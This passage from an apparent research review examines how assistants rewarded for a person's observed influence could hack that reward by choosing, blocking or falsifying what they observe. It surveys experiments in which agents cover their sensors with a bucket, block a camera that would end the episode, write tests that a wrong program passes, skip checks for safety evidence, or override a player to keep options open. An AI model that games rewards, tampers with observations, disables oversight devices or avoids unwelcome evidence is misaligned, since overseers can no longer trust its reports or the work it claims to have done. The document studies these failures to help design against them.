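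Their analysis also identifies a natural check on tampering. If the agent acts on the same observations that determine its reward, corrupting them deprives it of information it may need. Separate sensors for the reward remove this drawback, so the net incentive to tamper grows. An assistant with a single camera is subject to the check only for information it can use. For example, if it never needs to know which of two lamps is lit, it loses nothing by not looking.

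### Rewards computed from beliefs

Amodei and colleagues describe an equivalent reward over actions and observations, which always exists but is often too complicated to use. It comes from turning the partially observed problem into a fully observed one whose states are the agent's beliefs. A belief is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to the possible states of the world, given everything it has done and seen.

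Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a cruder argument. If some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, a reward function that depends on the whole history can be written to reward the agent only while it has acted that way. In their grid, it would reward one step up, some steps to the right and then a halt. But a designer who could write that reward function could more easily program the behaviour directly.

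They find more promise in Hibbard's idea of computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the state. An agent that tapes a fake diamond to its lens knows it has done so. Its belief about the goal area therefore doesn't change, and neither does its reward.

The arithmetic shows why this changes the incentive to look or look away. Let b(s) be the probability that the agent gives to state s, and r(s) the reward that the designer would give if s were known to be the state. The belief-based reward is then

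Σₛ b(s) · r(s)

An agent that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect an observation to shift them in a direction it chooses. The observation may raise or lower a probability, but the expected change is zero. Choosing what to observe can therefore raise the agent's expected reward only by leading to better actions later.

For an assistant, r(s) would be the person's true influence in state s. In the example of the person who points at the lit lamp, this influence is zero whichever lamp is lit, so the average is also zero and the assistant earns nothing by looking away. The assistant would also get credit for influence that it can't see but has good reason to believe exists.

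It matters a great deal where the beliefs enter the formula. Suppose a designer simply replaced the observations with beliefs:

I(human action; future belief | present belief)

The lamp hack still scores one bit after this change, because the person's pointing predicts which lamp the robot will end up certain about. The designer has to calculate the influence separately within each possible state and then average the results, because a single calculation on the blended belief still rewards the robot for being unsure.

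Everitt and colleagues note that the belief-based approach requires a reward function that matches how the agent's model encodes its beliefs. One model might encode 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function built for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour under the second. An agent that accounts for such changes in encoding may therefore have an incentive to prevent updates to its model. If the reward function is fixed, an agent that plans as if its current model will keep choosing its actions has no instrumental goal to influence later versions of that model.

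The observations also have to reveal progress on the task at least sometimes, or the agent has no reason to represent that progress in its beliefs. Unlike the cleaning robot, which had a reason to shut its eyes, an agent has a reason to look if the designer withholds reward until it's clear that the task is done.

All of this assumes that the agent has a decent model of the world. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this but replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, if it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, it may shoot itself in the head while drying its hair. The reply is fair for errors that cause accidents. But if an assistant misjudges what someone can do in a room it never enters, the error might not cause an accident, so it might go uncorrected for a long time.

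### Which assumptions an empowerment reward meets

ESR fits the basic setting that Everitt and colleagues analyse. Time comes in steps, the actions and observations are well defined, and the assistant learns while it acts in the world where its reward is computed. Its reward function and predictive models are presumably also *private*, meaning they affect the world only through the assistant's actions.

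The results on belief-based reward also require a fixed reward function, but ESR computes its reward from two learned models that keep training on data the assistant's behaviour produces. Everitt and colleagues further assume that the reward depends only on the current state. But a person's influence over the future also depends on what the assistant does next, because the assistant could undo whatever the person does.

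One of their results on reward function tampering also requires that the reward function contain no information about how the world works. ESR's two models predict how the world will unfold, so they contain a lot of that information.

Everitt and colleagues leave instrumental goals that come from "intrinsic objectives" for later work. An agent works out these objectives from its own experience instead of from an assigned task, and empowerment is a standard example. The paper's guarantees therefore don't transfer directly to an empowerment reward, and someone would have to redo the analysis with a reward function that learns.

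### Bridge interfaces

Csaky's draft comes closer to the problem of choosing a view, because its model includes the direction of the camera. Csaky calls whatever connects an agent to the world a *bridge interface* and divides it into two sides, both of which affect what the agent observes. The agent's side includes the pose of its camera and the wording of its queries. The world's side includes the lighting, anything that blocks the line of sight, and whether the agent has permission to look.

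An agent can often change the world's side too, by walking round an obstacle or switching on a light. If an assistant with a fixed camera shuts a door to keep somebody in frame, it controls its view entirely through the world's side.

Csaky proves that an agent pursuing influence need not become well informed. An agent that can set a display to any of 2ᵐ patterns has m bits of empowerment even if it never learns anything about a hidden fact, while an agent that can only observe may know that fact perfectly and have no empowerment. Good prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge either. Someone who is about to wipe a blackboard can predict that it will be blank without having read what was on it.

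Csaky also works out the best behaviour exactly in some small cases. In one, an agent can either inspect a 4-bit secret that its task depends on or control an irrelevant 8-bit display. The agent that maximises empowerment picks the display and has to guess the secret, so it is right one time in sixteen.

The theorem that bears on choosing a view is the one about the *spread*, which limits how much you can lose by optimising one score in place of another. Its proof is short. Write O for observed influence and T for true influence, and suppose that the assistant picks the option with the highest O when another option has the highest T. The loss is

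T(best) − T(chosen) = [T(best) − O(best)] + [O(best) − O(chosen)] + [O(chosen) − T(chosen)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because the assistant chose the option with the highest O. The other two brackets add up to T − O at the best option minus T − O at the chosen one, which can't exceed the difference between the largest and smallest values of T − O. If O is within 0.1 bits of T for every option, the loss is therefore at most 0.2 bits.

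This guarantee is demanding because the gap has to be similar for every combination of view and action within the assistant's reach. A designer who checks that the camera captures the person's influence well in its usual position therefore learns little about what the assistant will do. A movable camera adds options, so it can only widen the spread or leave it the same, but it may still help in practice. With the door to the second room, making the camera movable leaves the spread at 2.69 bits but reduces the loss from 2 bits to zero.

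Csaky proves that influence over observations can't exceed influence over the state, but only for a fixed schedule of sensor settings. The proof doesn't cover an assistant that moves its camera in response to the person. Suppose a person points left or right and the camera turns to follow. The next view reveals which way the person pointed, so the assistant scores one bit, though nothing else in the room has changed. If the designer counts the camera's direction as part of the state, the person has influenced the state by causing the camera to move. If the designer leaves it out, observed influence exceeds true influence, and the assistant can produce this excess whenever somebody gestures.

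The draft is a single-author preprint. The author discloses that a large language model helped propose the theorems and draft the proofs, and reports having checked the final versions. This matters less for the results used here, since a reader can verify them by hand. The theory concerns an agent's influence through its own actions and doesn't model an assistant that measures someone else's influence, but the theorem about the spread still applies because it holds for any two scores.

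### Sensors in the original definition

So far, observed influence has figured as a faulty stand-in for true influence. The 2005 paper that introduced empowerment took the opposite view. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, defined the measure as

max I(a sequence of n actions; the agent's sensor reading n steps later)

The channel ends at the agent's own sensor, and the paper deliberately excludes control that is visible only from a "god's eye view". For example, a neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but you will never know you have this control if you never perceive the result.

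Klyubin and colleagues also ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right, and answer that it depends on what you perceive. The two actions have the same result if you see only the page, but different results if you also see and feel your hands. An assistant exploits the measure's dependence on perception if it keeps a person's hands in view and so scores well no matter how many drawers are stuck.

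They treat changing sensors as one of two proper ways to raise empowerment. The other is moving to a place where one's actions have clearer effects. In one experiment, an agent is on an infinite grid with a signal source at the centre. At each step it can stay put or move to one of the four adjacent cells. Its sensor has up to twenty sampling points and reports which of them receives the strongest signal. An evolutionary search looks for the layout of points that gives the most empowerment over four steps.

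At the centre of the grid, the search reached 4.32 bits (log₂ 20), the most that a sensor with twenty readings can deliver. At a position twenty cells across and twenty up, it reached only 2.81 bits. The difference comes entirely from how well the sensor distinguishes the cells the agent can reach. Four steps can take the agent to any of 41 cells from any starting point, so its influence over its own position is log₂ 41 = 5.36 bits in both places.

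The method of this experiment was thus to choose a view that raised the score. Klyubin and colleagues also knew that the measure can favour influence that is perceptible but pointless. They note that if sight takes resources, maximising empowerment would lead a creature living in total darkness to lose its eyes. If the creature could produce a flash, it would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including Polani, still treat empowerment in *Active Inference* as the capacity of the channel from actions to anticipated observations.

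### The person's effect on the robot's sensors

One proposal goes further and makes a person's effect on a robot's sensors a goal in its own right. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, look for a workable counterpart to Asimov's fictional laws, one that wouldn't require the robot to understand human language and conventions. The robot's own empowerment gives it a reason to preserve itself, and the person's empowerment gives it a reason to protect the person. The third quantity, human-to-robot *transfer empowerment*, is meant to make it respond to what the person does:

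max I(human actions; the robot's later sensor readings)

A robot in another room with no view of the person scores zero. One that can tell eight gestures apart can score 3 bits. A robot can raise its score by staying close, keeping the person in view, and reacting to them so that their actions change what it senses next. The camera that follows a pointing finger scores well, which seems right in this case because people who point usually want someone to look.

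Observed influence also connects a person's actions to a machine's sensors, but it depends on the person's habits, as effective empowerment does. An assistant that stands and watches is therefore not reward hacking if its designer wanted it to be attentive.

This defence is weaker if the designer wanted the person to have more influence over the world and used the assistant's sensors only for lack of anything better. Salge and Polani distinguish that aim from giving the person more influence over what the assistant senses. Under the 2005 definition, a person's empowerment depends on how much their actions can affect what their own sensors register, so it rises when the robot frees a stuck drawer, even if the robot is looking the other way.

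Keeping both terms doesn't guarantee that the robot will help, however. In the example where a crate blocks four of the eight drawers in a person's cabinet, the person's plain empowerment, counting only which drawer opens, is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, because there are five possible outcomes: one of the four free drawers opens, or none does. Without the crate it is 3 bits. Suppose a designer adds the person's empowerment to the transfer empowerment with equal weight, and the robot has ten steps, four of which it would spend out of sight of the cabinet if it moved the crate. Watching earns 46.4 bits and moving the crate earns 45.3, so the robot watches. If the designer gives the person's empowerment double weight, the totals become 69.7 and 72.6, and the robot moves the crate.

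## Experiments in which agents could alter or avoid observations

An ideal planner uses a delusion box as soon as doing so increases its expected reward, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to find a shortcut before it can prefer it. It therefore takes experiments to learn whether such agents find one.

An agent can interfere with its observations by falsifying a sensor, so that the reading is wrong, by blocking it, so that there is no useful reading, or by pointing it elsewhere, so that the reading is right but concerns a different part of the world. An assistant that chooses its view to raise observed influence is pointing the sensor, but most of the experimental evidence concerns falsified or blocked sensors. The closest evidence about pointing comes from agents that learn to watch a noisy television and from an experiment in which a language model chose its own tests, though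 none of these agents was rewarded for a person's influence.

### Tomatoes that look watered

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) contains the classic example of an agent falsifying its own view. The paper presents a set of small grid worlds, some of which pair the agent's reward with a hidden score for what the designer wants. In the tomato task, the agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, while the hidden score counts those that are watered. On one square, the agent can put a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered to it.

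Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They used 20 random seeds and discarded the worst-performing quarter of the runs. Both agents reached high reward but did badly on the hidden score, because they learned to alter their observations instead of watering the plants.

A real bucket would leave the agent in darkness, but this one shows it a false picture of a thriving garden. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to know that it hasn't found an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes at once. An agent with a memory could find out by stepping away, because a sprinkler would leave the tomatoes wet. But it has no reason to check, since it earns the same reward either way.

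The bucket wouldn't help an assistant that earns reward for a person's influence, because an observation that never changes earns zero reward. The experiment shows that ordinary learning algorithms can exploit differences between the observation and the actual state, but not that they would learn to avoid only some observations, as an influence reward favours.

More recently, Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the task to four language models without training them on it. These are the averages over 100 episodes of up to 50 steps:

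| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Qwen3-235B-Instruct's scores are identical, as they would be if it never used the bucket, and it kept the most tomatoes watered. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps for the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. However, a model might have stepped onto the bucket square by mistake, because the prompts described the grid, the agent and the available actions, but not the purpose of the task or its reward. In another task from the same set, Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook a tile that could shut it down for something to collect and walked onto it. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but not on the tomato task.

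More recently, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) used the task as one of the environments for testing a method meant to prevent reward hacking.

### Several sensors that agree falsely

If one sensor is easy to fool, a designer might add more. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where an AI system manipulates several measurements at once, so that they all indicate a success that never happened. The paper introduces four text datasets for testing ways to detect this.

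The simplest dataset consists of short Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault holding a diamond. Three measurements check whether the diamond is still there: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and the vault's printed description. In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector's code has already overwritten the shine reading and the description, so all three measurements indicate that the diamond is safe. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive.

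They then trained a language model to predict the measurements from the programs. For the diamonds, its data included 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which a tenth were fake positives. The detection methods had to separate real positives from fake ones without the true answers for the untrusted examples. A method's score is the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 50%.

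On the diamond dataset, four techniques beat the simple baselines, but the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about whether they come close to a detector trained on the true answers. Another dataset contains stories written by GPT-4 about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditor instead. The best technique on these stories was learning to recognise cases where the measurements contradict each other, but it was still far from perfect.

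Roger and colleagues created the discrepancies themselves instead of training an AI to tamper. No agent was trying to achieve anything, so these experiments have no scores on a stated and an intended objective. The results show how well a detector works, but not whether an agent would learn to tamper.

Nearly all the tampering is falsification, but the dataset of programming problems contains something closer to a poor choice of what to observe. In one example, a function should add two numbers, and the tests are 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The function passes both by doubling the first number. Nobody has interfered with the tests, and both results are correct, but neither test uses two different numbers.

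None of the techniques came close to matching the ideal detector on this dataset, and the simple baselines did better than most of them. Roger and colleagues think the scores were low mainly because the language model was poor at predicting the test results, so the scores may not mean that incomplete coverage is especially hard to detect.

### Blocking the camera

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) includes a camera task in which an agent pushes boxes around a small grid with a hole in one corner. The designer wants one box in the hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step. If it first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole before the episode ends.

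MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to maximise only its immediate reward, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful each action will be later. Farquhar and colleagues first worked out the agents' behaviour by value iteration, which calculates the best action in every situation. With perfect approval, the agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in a single box, as intended, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera.

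*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for a neural network trained on the same task. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and did the intended task in 7.7%. Under MONA, it never hacked and did the intended task in 99.9% of cases. These figures come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the original report but don't come from a new training run.

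Heath also ran small pilots in which a learned model replaced the perfect overseer. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The pilots used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the absence of hacking may only mean that the agent had learned very little.

The episodes last at most 50 steps, so the step penalties can't exceed 0.5 in total. An agent that gets both boxes in therefore earns at least 1.5, while an agent that does the intended task earns less than 1, so it's not surprising that a capable learner blocks the camera.

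But the agent sees the whole grid throughout without the camera, and it earns the point for a box in the hole whether or not the camera sees the box. Blocking the camera disables the device that would have stopped the agent, without changing what the agent knows. By contrast, an assistant that blocked its own camera would lose observed influence, as it would with any blank view.

Planning ahead also has opposite effects in the two cases. In the camera task, the agent has to plan ahead to hack, because it spends steps blocking the camera and collects the extra point later. In the example of the cabinet and the crate, helping is what requires planning ahead, so short-sightedness alone favours the hack. A MONA-trained assistant would go for the trolley only if the overseer's approval for doing so outweighed the influence it missed on the way.

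### Choosing which tests to pass

Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues comes closer to letting an agent choose what to observe. They gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a programming problem in plain English. The model first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output, and then wrote a program. In the first step, a second language model rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. In the second step, the reward was the share of the model's own tests that its program passed.

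Gemini was already good at such problems, so its prompt described it as a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. This left room for improvement during training. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct tests that all had the same answer. For a program that should recognise prime numbers, such tests might use only 4, 6, 8 and 9, so a program that always answers "not prime" would pass them all.

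Across ten random seeds, the models trained this way got high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with MONA got lower rewards and did better on those tests. Farquhar and colleagues plot the comparison as training curves and confirm that both kinds of model tried the hack during training.

Every test result in this experiment is accurate, but the model raised its score by choosing where to examine the program. An assistant might do the same by aiming its camera at the part of a room that gives it the best score. Among experiments that involved training a language model, this one provides the clearest evidence that a learner can exploit its choice of what to observe.

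It still doesn't show which views an influence reward would favour. The model was rewarded for its pass rate, so it gained from tests that all have the same answer. An assistant rewarded for influence would instead look for places where its observations vary as much as possible with what the person does.

### Watching television

A *curiosity* reward comes closer, since it depends on information. The agent receives it for observations that it fails to predict, which is meant to make it explore. Researchers noticed early on that this could go wrong if the world contained a television showing random pictures. The agent can never learn to predict the next picture, so it keeps receiving reward for watching.

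*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment by adding a television to a maze, along with an action that changed the channel. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) cites this as a case in which the agent was drawn to the television instead of looking for the goal, and calls this "couch-potato" behaviour.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* points out that partial observability can cause the same problem even when the world isn't random, because an event looks unpredictable to an agent that can't see what causes it. This resembles the robot that looks away from the lamps until a person has pointed at the lit one. In both cases, the future looks more informative because the agent knows less about the present.

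*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) shows the harm of watching most clearly. It describes a simple agent that learned in episodes of eight steps. The agent could flip at random between two states, which represented watching television, or go on to a state with real rewards. When the curiosity bonus parameter η was 4 or more, the agent reliably learned to watch television, which raised its total reward including the bonus but lowered its true reward.

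In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent's task is to find a red box in a 3D maze, but it carries the television with it and can choose to watch it at any moment. The experimenters compared the novelty bonus at seven moments and found that it was highest when the agent watched the noise, which shows that the incentive exists. They also found that their modification made the agent less susceptible to it.

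The harm can be modest. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent given a novelty bonus with one that uses a goal-directed method called SGCRL. The agent with the bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television, but adding the television reduced its success rate by only about 11%, compared with about 8% for the other agent.

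These agents' sensors work properly, and the agents earn more reward because of what they expose the sensors to. In that respect, the television experiments resemble the failure at issue more than the bucket and blocked-camera cases do. But the reward is different, because static doesn't increase observed influence.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes a method meant to fix curiosity rewards by counting only what the agent can affect. It notes that the method still fails if the agent has the television's remote control, because the agent's own actions then bring up the unpredictable pictures.

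Whether a television would attract an assistant with an influence reward depends on what the remote does. Suppose the remote has one button, which a person presses half the time, and each press shows a random picture from a large set. The assistant can tell from the screen whether the person pressed the button, so it records almost 1 bit of influence, however many pictures there are. If the remote has eight buttons for eight recognisable channels, and the person uses them equally often, each press gives 3 bits. Channel-flicking could then attract an assistant as doodling would, but the television experiments don't test this.

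### Robots that direct their own sensors

Researchers in *active perception* train agents to control what they observe. A robot might move its camera to see round an obstacle, or move its fingers over an object to identify it. If the reward came from the robot's own view, this would be a natural place to look for this kind of reward hacking. In several recent experiments, however, the designers took the training signal from information that the agent doesn't have.

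*Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that earns a bonus for discovering new parts of its surroundings. The bonus counts the small volumes of space whose status changes from unknown to free or occupied. The designers calculate it from the simulator's global map, which they withhold from the robot. The robot acts on its own partial, noisy map.

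In *Apple* (2025), the agent must estimate a property, such as an object's class or pose, while deciding how to move its sensor. The designers score each estimate against the true value, so the agent gets no reward for an interesting but irrelevant view. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) extends this kind of training to physical robots, including one that searches possible hiding places for an object. During training, a component that estimates how well the robot is doing gets extra information.

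So agents can learn to direct their sensors with some skill, which the hack would require. The experiments can't show whether the agents would have misused that skill if their reward had been computed from their own observations. The experiments also relied on a global map to score the agents, and nobody has such a map of a person's influence to score a household assistant against.

In a monitored Markov decision process, the agent's actions affect whether it sees its reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves the room. The agent no longer sees any reward, but the task hasn't changed, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. The agent therefore has nothing to gain from hiding its failures, unlike the cleaning robot, which was not penalized for messes it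 couldn't see.

### Language models that decline to look

A language-model agent that fails to use information may not have avoided it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) placed solutions to agents' tasks where the agents would come across them. On a set of software problems, both models examined failed to mention the solution in more than 96% of the cases analysed. The agents interacted with the solutions more often when they had a larger reasoning budget, so they seem to have overlooked the solutions rather than deliberately avoided them.

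*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) provides the best documented case of avoidance. The models play professionals in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity who decide whether to deploy a system. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and cancelling earns 0. Before deciding, a model may inspect evidence about a possible safety problem, or it may deploy without looking.

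In one experiment with 50 scenarios, Tafveez varied the point penalty for inspecting the evidence. All four models always inspected it when there was no penalty and no further consequences. With a 60-point penalty, the inspection rate fell to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3, the oldest of the four.

A model may skip a check because the check deducts too many points, rather than to avoid bad news. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a problem, and that a problem always causes a failure unless the model finds it and cancels. Deploying without checking then earns 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 = 75 points on average. Checking first earns an average of 90 points if there is no deduction, but only 30 if the check deducts 60. If the chance of a problem is 70%, checking first is better than deploying without checking, even with the 60-point deduction.

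In some scenarios, looking was free but created a duty to deal with any problem and could delay or cancel the project. o3 inspected the evidence only 40% of the time in these scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 90%, while the other two models still always looked. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, o3's rate went back up to 86%. o3 seems to have avoided the evidence mainly because looking put its payoff at risk.

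This may not have been a miscalculation. With a 10% chance of a problem, skipping the free check is the better choice if checking has more than a one-in-six chance of getting the project cancelled. On the same assumptions, skipping it is never the better choice when the chance of a problem is 40% or 70%.

Tafveez also had another language model classify the models' stated reasons. In the main benchmark, it classified 99% of o3's explanations for skipping as reasoning about expected value and none as *strategic ignorance*, meaning a wish not to know. Such explanations do not reliably show what caused a decision. Tafveez changed one feature of a scenario at a time and found that the models often failed to mention features that affected their decisions.

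Tafveez picked some of the scenarios for their low inspection rates, so the 40% figure doesn't estimate how often o3 avoids evidence in general. The effect also seems to depend on the wording. In the main benchmark, o3 and the other models inspected more when warned that a request for evidence might trigger a review and cancel the project than when faced with a high fee.

Tafveez prompted the models but didn't train them on these payoffs, so the experiment doesn't show a model learning to skip the check. The scoring also differs from observed influence, because a failed launch loses 150 points whether or not the model ran the check. o3 could protect a project from cancellation by skipping the check, but it couldn't make a failure count as a success. The robot with the lamps can do the equivalent of that, because looking away earns it a bit of influence that the person never had.

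## Experiments with assistants trained to empower people

Several groups have trained assistants to increase a person's influence. The hack can only appear if the reward depends on what the assistant observes and the assistant can change what it observes, and none of the main experiments meets both conditions. They do show how designers estimate influence in practice, and some produced related failures.

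### AvE: how far the possible futures spread

Du and colleagues did the earliest such experiments in *AvE*. Their assistant gets an ordinary reward, for instance for avoiding collisions, plus a weighted bonus for the person's empowerment. Calculating empowerment properly was too slow for training with real people, so they instead used a simulator to play out some random sequences of actions from the present state and set the bonus to the variance of the final states. If the sequences all end in roughly the same place, the bonus is small.

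However, the variance also includes spread that the person didn't cause. Suppose a person at position 0 can step to −1 or +1, so the variance of their final position is 1. If the wind instead blows them to −1 or +1 whatever they do, the variance is still 1, but they have no influence. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. An assistant that applied it to its own camera images might therefore increase its reward by watching static, which would earn nothing if the reward were mutual information. The AvE assistants couldn't do this because the simulator supplied the final states.

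In the first test, a simulated human heads for a goal on a grid, and the assistant can move blocks that are too heavy for the human. The assistant always sees the blocks and the human but never the goal. This world was small enough for Du and colleagues to count the distinct end states in 1,000 simulated sequences and compare the count with the variance.

They also compared both with an assistant that infers the human's goal. With the human in the centre of the grid and a block on each side, goal inference succeeded in every trial when it had two candidate goals and one was right. It succeeded in 55% of trials when the true goal wasn't among the candidates, and in 50% when every space was a candidate. It failed by pushing a block onto the true goal. The human then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further clues. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but the human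 took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 under goal inference with two candidates including the true goal. When the empowerment assistant used the variance instead of the count, the human took 6.71 steps.

The second test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. An AI copilot receives the player's inputs and can override them. It sees the craft's position, speed and tilt, whether the craft is touching the ground, and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the flags. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two copilots, in varying order and without knowing how they differed. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that got the empowerment bonus.

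The empowerment bonus improved results for human players, but this doesn't show that empowerment is enough on its own. Both copilots were also rewarded for landing between the flags, and the empowerment bonus had a weight of only 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Du and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant that mainly optimises for empowerment can prevent landing altogether.

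Hovering keeps more futures open than landing does. How the designers calculated the bonus may have made this worse, because the random sequences measure where the craft could go, and the player and the copilot share control of it. A copilot that ignores the player can therefore collect a bonus for control the player no longer has. This is reward hacking in the broad sense, and it comes from what the designers measured. The copilot had a fixed set of readings, so it couldn't have improved its score by choosing which ones to observe.

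### ESR: from matching futures to a reward

ESR, the method introduced with the warning, learns to estimate influence from experience, without needing a simulator. It uses *contrastive learning*, which here means training a model to distinguish the future that followed a situation from futures that followed other situations.

The assistant first acts alongside the human and stores what happens. Myers and colleagues then draw a batch of moments from this store. For each moment, they take the state, both agents' actions, and the state a random number of steps later. One network turns the present state and the two actions into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the future state. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how well the present and future match.

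Training raises the score of each true pair relative to the mismatched ones. The model has to pick the right future for each present, and also the right present for each future. A future that is common everywhere turns up often as a wrong answer, so it can't get a high score just for being common. With enough training, the score approaches

log [probability of this future given the state and both actions / its overall probability]

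plus a constant. A third network learns the same thing without the human's action. The assistant's reward is the first score minus the second.

For example, suppose a pot of soup is ready in 5% of the stored futures. Given the present state and the robot's action, the probability is 10%, and it rises to 40% if we also know that the human has just picked up an onion. If the soup turns out to be ready, the first score is log₂(0.40/0.05) = 3 bits and the second is log₂(0.10/0.05) = 1 bit, leaving out the constants, so the reward is 2 bits. The overall probability of 5% cancels out, so the reward depends on how much the human's action changed the soup's chances and not on how rare the soup is. Individual rewards can be negative, but on average they add up to effective empowerment. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the assistant to increase its reward, while the networks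 keep learning from new experience.

Both scores take the robot's own action into account. The theory doesn't require this, but Myers and colleagues found that it helped, especially with more obstacles. It would also matter for an assistant with a movable camera. If the robot turned the camera regardless of what the person did, both scores would account for the turn, and the reward would not count it as the person's influence. If the robot turned it a moment later *because* of what the person did, only the score that includes the person's action could account for the turn in advance, so the reward would go up.

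### How well ESR worked

Myers and colleagues first used the blocks task from AvE, with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With 2 blocks, ESR and AvE reached similar results, though ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR earned significantly more reward, and AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random. They report learning curves averaged over 20 training runs.

They then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes in a small kitchen. The simulated human was a model trained to imitate human players. The scores are the rewards the pair earned:

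| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR scored highest in all three kitchens. In Cramped Room it scored more than twice as much as reward inference and about 18 times as much as AvE, but these were weak baselines there, since the random assistant beat both. ESR beat the random assistant by between 21% and 40%. That's decent evidence that the reward carries some useful information about how to help, in a setting with one simulated human and a complete view of the kitchen.

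The ESR experiment isn't evidence about whether assistants hack their reward by choosing what to observe, because its two agents shared one state and the robot couldn't choose its view. Other kinds of reward hacking by the assistants might have shown up as a poor score in the game.

In Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant learned to wait until the human put an onion in an empty pot and then add one of its own, even though another pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues explain that it was maximising the impact of the human's actions by following their lead. The human's choice of pot now determined where two onions went instead of one. This may well be helpful in a kitchen, but it shows that an assistant can raise a person's measured influence by making its own behaviour depend on theirs, like the camera that follows a pointing finger.

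A search for a published version of the partial-observability test that Myers and colleagues planned turned up none, though that doesn't rule one out.

### Empower: influence in a program's text

Several of the same researchers next applied effective empowerment to language models that help people write programs. Their method, Empower, comes from *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. The state is the text of the program so far. The assistant suggests some more text, and the person accepts or rejects it and then types something. The person's influence is the mutual information between the next token they type (a word or part of a word) and the text that eventually results:

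I(next token; future text | text so far) = H(next token | text so far) − H(next token | future text, text so far)

The influence is at most the first term, the uncertainty about what the person will type next. Empower estimates this limit from a single example, using how unlikely the person's actual text is under a language model.

In the simplified model of programming behind this formula, people only add text. If the future text still contains the token a person typed, anyone who reads it knows what the token was, so the second term is zero. The person's influence then equals the unpredictability of their typing, and an arbitrary variable name can count as much as a decision about how the program works.

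Empower selects predictable text for the assistant to learn to write, rather than using this number as a reward. The experimenters cut off a finished program at a random point and kept the text that followed for as long as its combined probability stayed above a threshold of about 0.80 in the simulated experiments. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. The running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42, so the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the person.

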